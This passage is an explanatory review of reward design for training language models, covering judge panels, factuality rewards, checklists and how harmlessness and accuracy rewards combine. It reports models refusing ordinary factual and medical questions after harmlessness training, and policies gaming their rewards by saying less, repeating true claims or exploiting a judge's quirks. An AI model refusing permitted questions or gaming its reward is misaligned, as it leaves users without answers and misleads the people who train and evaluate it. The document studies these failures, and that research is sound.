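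The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. On two other datasets, the panel did worse than its best member. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one. But a developer without labels may not know which judge is best, so a panel can still be safer than a judge picked at random. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still beat every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding another from the same family.

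Language models also share mistakes about facts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. This overlap matters between a judge and the policy it trains, as well as among the judges in a jury.

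Yue and Vance tested how training with a jury of judges affects a policy. On PopQA, when one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A strict majority vote of five judges therefore rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers about former states. After training, Llama refused to give 95% of the former-state capitals it had known, and Qwen refused to give 85%.

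This jury was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it mostly removed errors that were less likely to spread to new questions. Voting cancels errors peculiar to one judge and keeps the ones judges share. Only 9% of the effect of one judge's own mistaken acceptances carried over to new questions, compared with 26% when Yue and Vance also counted the mistakes that judges had in common. A looser jury might do better, since it rejected only two of the twelve answers from one policy and four from the other, but Yue and Vance did not train a policy with it.

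Zhou's results show a similar limit for wrong answers. A panel of three judges from different families accepted an answer only if all three judges did, yet it accepted 55% of the trained policy's wrong answers in one run and an average of 65% over three runs. Training against a panel of this kind raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73% without improving accuracy. A fourth judge, not used in training, also accepted more wrong answers.

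### Refusals after harmlessness training

A harmlessness judge that favours refusals could make a policy withhold facts, much as the strict judges did. Some policies trained for harmlessness do refuse harmless factual questions. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained policies on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness and tested them on TruthfulQA, where there is generally no safety reason to refuse. Two methods that used separate reward models produced refusal rates of 18.9% and 21.2%. Three methods based on DPO, which learns directly from ranked pairs, produced rates of 6.5% to 10.1%.

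Liang and colleagues then replaced DPO with reinforcement learning against reward models, keeping the rest of their method the same. This raised refusals from 10% to 70% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 26% to 83% for a Mistral model. They suspect that the models over-optimised the harmlessness reward. They do not report how often the models refused before this training, and some refusals may have been better than repeating a misconception. But a model that refuses about four-fifths of ordinary factual questions is of little use, even if its other answers are all true. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) describes such refusals as reducing truthfulness "by omission".

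Models can also learn needless refusals without a judge. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes them to wording in harmful training prompts that also appears in harmless ones. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on examples of refusals reached about a 10% probability of refusing an ordinary prompt in the early and middle stages of training. According to the paper, the model represents many harmless and harmful prompts similarly, so learning to refuse one kind affects the other. Yue and Vance's former-state capitals may have been lost in a similar way, with the effect of a few examples spreading to everything that resembled them.

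There is also evidence that models keep the knowledge they refuse to share. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 models' answers about attitudes in the Middle East and North Africa with survey results. One model refused 9%, then 19%, then 36% of sensitive questions over three stages of training, but the answers it still gave did not become less accurate. Across the models, the probabilities they assigned to possible answers when refusing matched the surveys slightly better than the answers they gave freely. These questions concern people's values, and the training covered more than harmlessness, so the comparison with trivia is loose.

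Refusal rates have generally fallen since 2023, when Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts in *XSTest* (2023) and partly refused another 22%. On a different set of safe prompts in *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 refused 3.9% and Llama 3.3 refused 5.4%. Nearly all requests for definitions got a normal answer.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a more recent model, is an exception in biomedicine. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, found that it refused 17.4% of questions from a medical licensing test and 20.0% of questions about research abstracts. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of either set. Of the 258 licensing questions that Fable 5 missed or refused, the other three models all answered 215 correctly. Fable 5 was right on 96.6% of the licensing questions it answered.

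The refusals also clustered by subject. Basic science questions made up 92% of Fable 5's refusals on the licensing test, but only 45% of the questions it answered. A separate safety filter could be responsible for this apparent loss of a category, rather than anything the policy learned from a judge, because many refusals arrived as empty responses with a refusal code and some responses contained reasoning that the system then blocked. The problem does not extend to all of medicine. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Fable 5 refused only 0.5% of 610 mental-health conversations.

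Yue and Vance tried to connect these two lines of evidence by having two untrained policies respond to 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests and two judges score the responses. They expected the judges to reject harmless answers more often in some categories than in others, a pattern that a policy could learn as a rule. The rejections did not cluster by category, so Yue and Vance did not train a policy. Whether a harmlessness judge can make a policy stop giving a whole category of facts remains untested.

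## Feedback built for accuracy and its combination with harmlessness feedback

A developer who wants accurate answers can use a separate accuracy reward with its own source of truth, rather than rely on a harmlessness judge to reward accuracy. The experiments below supply accuracy labels directly, so they don't test transfer. None of them trains a policy on both a claim-by-claim accuracy reward and a harmlessness reward, so they give only indirect evidence about combining the two.

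### Checking a response claim by claim

A biography or a medical explanation often mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on it tells a policy little about what to change. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, scored each claim separately. For a prompt such as "Write a short biography of Yo-Yo Ma", their pipeline has five steps:

1. The language model writes ten biographies.
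2. GPT-3.5 splits each biography into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951".
3. A checker scores every claim, and the average becomes the biography's score.
4. Each of the 45 possible pairs of biographies becomes a training example, unless the scores tie. The biography with the higher score counts as the better one.
5. The model trains on these pairs with DPO.

The researchers tried two ways of checking a factual claim. In one, a small Llama model decides whether the relevant Wikipedia article supports the claim. The other needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns the claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a language model answers it 20 times. If 18 of the answers are "the cello", the claim scores 0.9. The question has to be precise, because "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might also draw the answer "basketball".

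This second score measures how confident the model is in an answer, not whether the biography gave that answer, so a biography that calls Ma a flautist would also get 0.9 for the claim. The method works to the extent that models make false claims mostly about subjects they are unsure of.

The table shows the average number of true and false claims per response for Llama 2 7B.

| Training | Biographies, true | Biographies, false | Medical answers, true | Medical answers, false |
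|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Meta's RLHF chat version | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Wikipedia check | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Consistency check | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Compared with supervised fine-tuning, training with the Wikipedia check added true claims and removed false ones. Training with the consistency check also removed false claims, but it removed a few true ones too. These counts come from the same kind of Wikipedia check that provided the reward, so the policy might have learned to satisfy the check without becoming more accurate. But when people checked responses from an earlier Llama model, they found that accuracy rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions. The main drawback was style, since GPT-4 rated most of the responses it compared as less conversational after training. Each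 policy was trained and tested on one narrow kind of prompt, so the results don't show how this training would affect a general assistant.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that training on more accurate examples can make a model less accurate. They trained Llama 2 7B to prefer biographies written with the help of retrieved text over its own. In the retrieval-assisted biographies, 55% of claims were true, compared with 39% in the model's own. Yet after training, only 24% of the model's claims were true. When they instead trained it on its own biographies, ranked by a fact checker, 42% were true. Lin and colleagues think the retrieval-assisted biographies taught the model to make claims about things it hadn't learned. This fits Yue and Vance's finding that rewards mostly select among answers a model can already give.

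The full *FLAME* method uses Llama 2 70B and a wide range of instructions. A language model first separates instructions that call for facts, such as "Please give me a brief history of coffee", from those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. Only instructions that call for facts are used to produce training pairs ranked by factual accuracy.

| Preference pairs used | True claims in biographies | Win rate against the first row |
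|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following only | 42.3% | 50.0% |
| Factual accuracy only | 47.1% | 40.8% |
| Both | 44.9% | 51.7% |
| Both, after factuality-aware fine-tuning | 47.9% | 51.2% |

Training on accuracy pairs alone made the model more truthful but less helpful. Combining them with the instruction-following pairs gave about half of the gain in accuracy without reducing helpfulness. The method in the last row recovers the rest by changing the earlier fine-tuning stage so that the model imitates its own responses to factual instructions and people's responses to everything else.

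Another weakness of ranking whole responses is that the better response may still contain false sentences. *Mask-DPO* (2025) describes a remedy that checks each sentence, so that the policy learns only from the correct sentences of the preferred response and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one.

### Why precision alone rewards saying less

A response's precision is the share of its claims that are true, and a policy can often raise it by saying less. Suppose a question calls for ten facts, and the policy has a 99% chance of getting one right and an 80% chance for each of the other nine. The table gives the expected reward under three designs, assuming independent errors. Coverage is the number of true claims divided by ten.

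| Response | True claims | Precision | 1 if error-free, otherwise 0 | Harmonic mean of precision and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States nothing | 0 | undefined | 1 | 0 |
| States the surest fact | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| States all ten | 8.19 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.82 |

Precision gives the one-fact response a higher score than a response with eight times as many true facts. The all-or-nothing reward favours the one-fact response even more strongly, and giving no answer scores higher still. Only the last design gives the highest score to the full answer.

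Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *From Refuse to Richness* by rewarding a response only if it contained no unsupported sentence. For Qwen3-4B, the share of fully supported responses rose from 21% to 41%, but coverage of the key information fell from 46% to 33%. For a Llama-based DeepSeek model, that share rose from 21% to 51%, while coverage fell from 36% to 16%.

Paying for detail is an obvious fix, but it creates a new problem. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, asked an early version of their policy who Leon Wildes is. It replied that Wildes is an immigration attorney, then listed a large number of correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well for both precision and detail. The researchers, most of them at Meta, therefore used a reward with three parts:

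reward = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if the answer beats the untrained model's, otherwise 0).

T is the number of claims in the response, and F is the number of those claims that web search results support. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model extracts the claims and compares them with the search results, which takes less than 5 seconds per response. A much smaller Llama model makes the comparison in the last term. It can detect that a lecture on immigration law doesn't answer the question even if it lacks the facts about Leon Wildes.

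The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with different weights and averaged the results over six tests.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
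| All three (λ = μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The third row has the highest precision and the lowest win rate, so choosing a policy only by measures of factual accuracy would favor the one whose answers users would probably like least. Rewarding precision alone didn't shorten the responses here, perhaps partly because the first term has T + 1 in its denominator. A response with one true claim scores only 0.5 on that term, while a response with ten scores 0.91.

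Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not check these results with human fact-checkers, whose cost they estimated at about $4 per response. The final tests used different models from those behind the training reward but the same general method of checking, so the policy could have learned some of that method's quirks.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) returned to an all-or-nothing reward and relied on the KL penalty to keep responses from getting shorter. They collected up to ten web pages for each prompt in advance. During training, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model compared the whole response with the most relevant passages and gave a reward of 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The table compares policies trained from Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval measures how often a language model prefers their responses to reference responses.

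| Reward | False claims in long responses | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| General quality, scored by a judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| Share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| No contradictions | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

In the second row, which bears on the main question of transfer, feedback from a judge that scored general quality without a source of truth made long responses slightly less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score for the response by only 0.1.

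With the no-contradictions reward, biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after), so the policy mostly cut false claims. This result depended on the weight of the KL penalty. In one set of runs, a weight of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative responses, and a weight of 0.003 prevented this. Another weakness of the design is that a false claim earns full reward if the collected pages don't mention the subject.

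On short questions, the trained policy often replied that it didn't know. It abstained on 55% of PopQA questions, and its accuracy on the ones it answered rose from 22% to 40%. By these figures, right answers fell from about 20 per 100 questions to 18. When the researchers made it answer every question, it did as well as before training, so it had kept its knowledge, as Yue and Vance's policies had.

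How often a policy should abstain depends on what each outcome earns. *TruthRL* (2025) makes this explicit by giving separate weights to correct answers (w₁), abstentions (w₂) and false answers (−w₃). If the policy has a probability p of being right, answering earns more than abstaining when

p > (w₂ + w₃) / (w₁ + w₃).

The no-contradictions reward has w₁ = w₂ = 1 and w₃ = 0, so answering would beat abstaining only if p, the policy's confidence in its answer, exceeded 1. Only the KL penalty keeps the policy answering. With w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0 and w₃ = 3, the policy should answer when it is more than 75% sure. *TruthRL* reports that false answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% in its main result.

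### Checklists of what an answer should contain

A developer can specify what a good answer to each question has to include, rather than rewarding length or detail in general. Wang and colleagues had two language models list the key points for every question and a third merge the lists. Rewarding coverage of these points alone raised coverage in Qwen3-4B from 46% to 55% but lowered the share of fully supported responses from 21% to 10%. They then combined three rewards, with a weight of 0.5 for full support, 0.4 for coverage and 0.1 for beating the untrained model's answer. This improved both measures modestly over their starting levels, to 50% for coverage and 27% for support. On questions about people that the model had to answer from memory, almost every response contained errors under each of the rewards, because none could supply the missing knowledge.

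*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an even worse result from rewarding coverage alone. After the policy was trained on medical questions, its responses beat the untrained model's only 10.6% of the time. They covered more of the checklist but were long and contained more errors and padding.

To fix this, they add a precision term that counts a sentence only if it is both correct and necessary. To measure necessity, they divide one unit of credit for each checklist item equally among the sentences that address it. If four sentences make the same point, each gets a quarter. A sentence with too little total credit counts as unnecessary. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and coverage, like the last column of the ten-fact example.

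With this reward, the win rate rose to 68.0%, and responses were much shorter with about the same coverage. But the reward relies on a weak check of correctness. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model judges each sentence without looking anything up, so the policy can learn that model's factual errors.

*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) tied the checklist to a source document. A language model wrote questions about each of roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents from the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information, with five to ten weighted criteria for a good answer. During training, the policy sees only the question, while the judge also sees the source passage and the criteria. The reward is the share of the total weight that the judge awards. Judges do far better with a reference, as earlier sections described, and here the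 reference requires no expert time.

On new questions, the reward rose from 26.1% for the untrained Llama 3.1 8B to 71.7%. Supervised fine-tuning on question–answer pairs from the same documents reached 41.8%. The policy also improved on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, from 25.2% to 33.9% on the main set and from 24.2% to 32.3% on a harder subset. The untrained model's GPQA scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so some of the gain could come from handling the format better.

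Splitting the score into criteria also reduces random error. If the judge's errors on the criteria are independent and have variance τ², the variance of the total reward is

τ² · Σwⱼ² / (Σwⱼ)².

Averaging ten equally weighted criteria cuts the variance to a tenth of the original, while averaging one criterion with a weight of 5 and five with a weight of 1 cuts it only to 0.3. Averaging doesn't remove errors that affect every criterion in the same way. For example, the judge receives a list of expected keywords for each criterion, so a policy might earn credit for a wrong explanation that uses the right vocabulary.

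Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not independently measure the judge's reliability. The same judge scored the policy in training and on the new questions, so the rise to 71.7% could come from the policy learning to exploit the judge. They also report only one training run. The smaller gain on GPQA is better evidence of real improvement because GPQA has its own answer key.

A checklist drawn from documents may also require facts that the policy doesn't know, a situation that backfired in Lin and colleagues' pilot study. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this with a checklist based on what the starting model knows. It adds a general preference reward to keep responses readable and a length penalty to keep them concise.

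### Adding harmlessness

A developer with separate scores for factual accuracy and harmlessness still needs one number to train the policy. (Training one judge on several criteria moves the problem into the judge.) The simplest rule is a weighted sum:

reward = w · (harmlessness) + (1 − w) · (accuracy).

The weight on harmlessness, w, affects whether the policy learns to answer sensitive questions correctly or to refuse. Suppose a correct answer to a medical question scores 0.6 for harmlessness and 1 for accuracy, and a refusal scores 0.95 and 0.5. The correct answer earns more reward if w is below about 0.59. Above that, the policy learns to refuse, even though the accuracy scores are right. A weight that suits medical questions may also be too low for questions about explosives, where accurate answers are more dangerous than wrong ones. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*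 (2025) criticises ad hoc sums for similar reasons.

Lin and colleagues tried a weighted sum of the instruction-following and factual accuracy scores. They multiplied the accuracy score by five because it ran from 0 to 1, while the instruction-following score ran from 1 to 5. The results were nearly the same as with separate pairs for each criterion. With the sum, 45.1% of claims were true and the win rate was 50.1%, compared with 44.9% and 51.7% for separate pairs. So a sum can work reasonably well when the two criteria rarely conflict strongly.

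Another option is to treat harmlessness as a limit, so that the policy maximises its other reward while keeping its average harm below a set level. Unlike in a sum of the two rewards, extra caution adds no reward once the policy is within the limit, so a refusal has no advantage over an answer that is safe enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a final test on held-out data, and the developer keeps the trained model only if the test shows with high confidence that the model meets the limit. That method uses helpfulness as the other reward, but an accuracy reward could take its place.

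*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan, describes how the company combines a penalty for false claims with its main reward. Baichuan rejects a simple penalty on the share of false claims because a policy can lower that share by repeating true ones. For example, if two of a response's ten claims are false, restating the true ones until there are 40 claims lowers the rate from 20% to 5%. Baichuan therefore groups claims that mean the same thing and checks one from each group. It also varies the size of the penalty with how well the response does on the medical task, so the policy can't treat avoiding errors as a separate goal.

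Developers can also choose the reward based on the type of prompt. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) trains a policy on a moderation tool's harm score for harmful prompts and on a general preference model's score for harmless and ambiguous ones. This gave a better balance between safety and refusals than using the preference model for everything. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) splits prompts in a similar way, and its reward for harmless prompts discourages needless refusals. Neither paper's reward for harmless prompts checks facts.

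Routing depends on sorting the prompts well. When Lin and colleagues applied accuracy pairs to every instruction instead of only the factual ones, the share of true claims in biographies rose by 2 points, but the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%. They also tried sorting individual sentences so that the checker skipped phrases like "Of course", but this lowered the share of true claims by 2 points, which they attribute to mistakes by the sentence classifier.

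### Llama 2's rule on a sensitive question

Meta combined routing with a safety cut-off when it trained Llama 2 in 2023. Its developers tagged the prompts that might draw unsafe responses, then used this rule:

- If the prompt has a tag, or the response's safety score is below 0.15, the reward is the safety score.
- Otherwise, the reward is the helpfulness score.

On Meta's safety test, 89% of the responses below the cut-off really were unsafe, but the cut-off caught only 55% of the unsafe responses.

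Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day. Meta's risk categories included unqualified medical, financial and legal advice, so this prompt might or might not be tagged. The scores below are invented.

| Response | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Reward with a tag | Reward without a tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dose | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Twice the correct dose | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
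| Refusal | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

With a tag, the refusal scores far higher than either answer, and the correct and wrong doses score the same. The rule leaves out the helpfulness score in that case, so the correct dose can score higher only if the safety model can tell which dose is correct. Without a tag, the policy learns to answer, but the correct dose scores only 0.02 higher than the wrong one. A helpfulness model that can't tell which dose is correct could just as easily score the wrong one higher. The tag therefore determines whether the policy answers, but the rule doesn't ensure that the answer is true.

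The reward also drops sharply below the cut-off. For a correct answer to an untagged prompt, a safety score of 0.16 gives a reward of 0.90, but a score of 0.14 gives only 0.14.

Before training, Meta also passed the scores through the logit function, log(s/(1 − s)), and rescaled them. The logit stretches differences near 0 and 1, so raising a score from 0.95 to 0.99 adds about 1.65 to its logit, ten times as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.54. On tagged prompts, a policy can therefore gain a lot of reward by making an already safe response more cautious.

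Meta found that needless refusals became more common as it added safety data. They remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more common on 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. The safety data could have caused this under other rules too.

A developer with a claim checker could change the rule so that tagged prompts use the safety score only as a cut-off. A response below the cut-off would get its safety score, and one above it would get an accuracy reward. With a cut-off of 0.5, all three responses to the paracetamol question would pass, and the checker would distinguish the correct dose from the wrong one. If a refusal earned less than a correct answer but more than a wrong one, training would favour refusal only when the policy was too likely to give the wrong dose.

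None of these studies tests such a rule, and it has a serious risk: when the safety model misses a dangerous response, the accuracy reward would favour the version with correct instructions. Meta's cut-off missed 45% of unsafe responses, so a developer would need a much better safety model before rewarding accuracy on tagged prompts.
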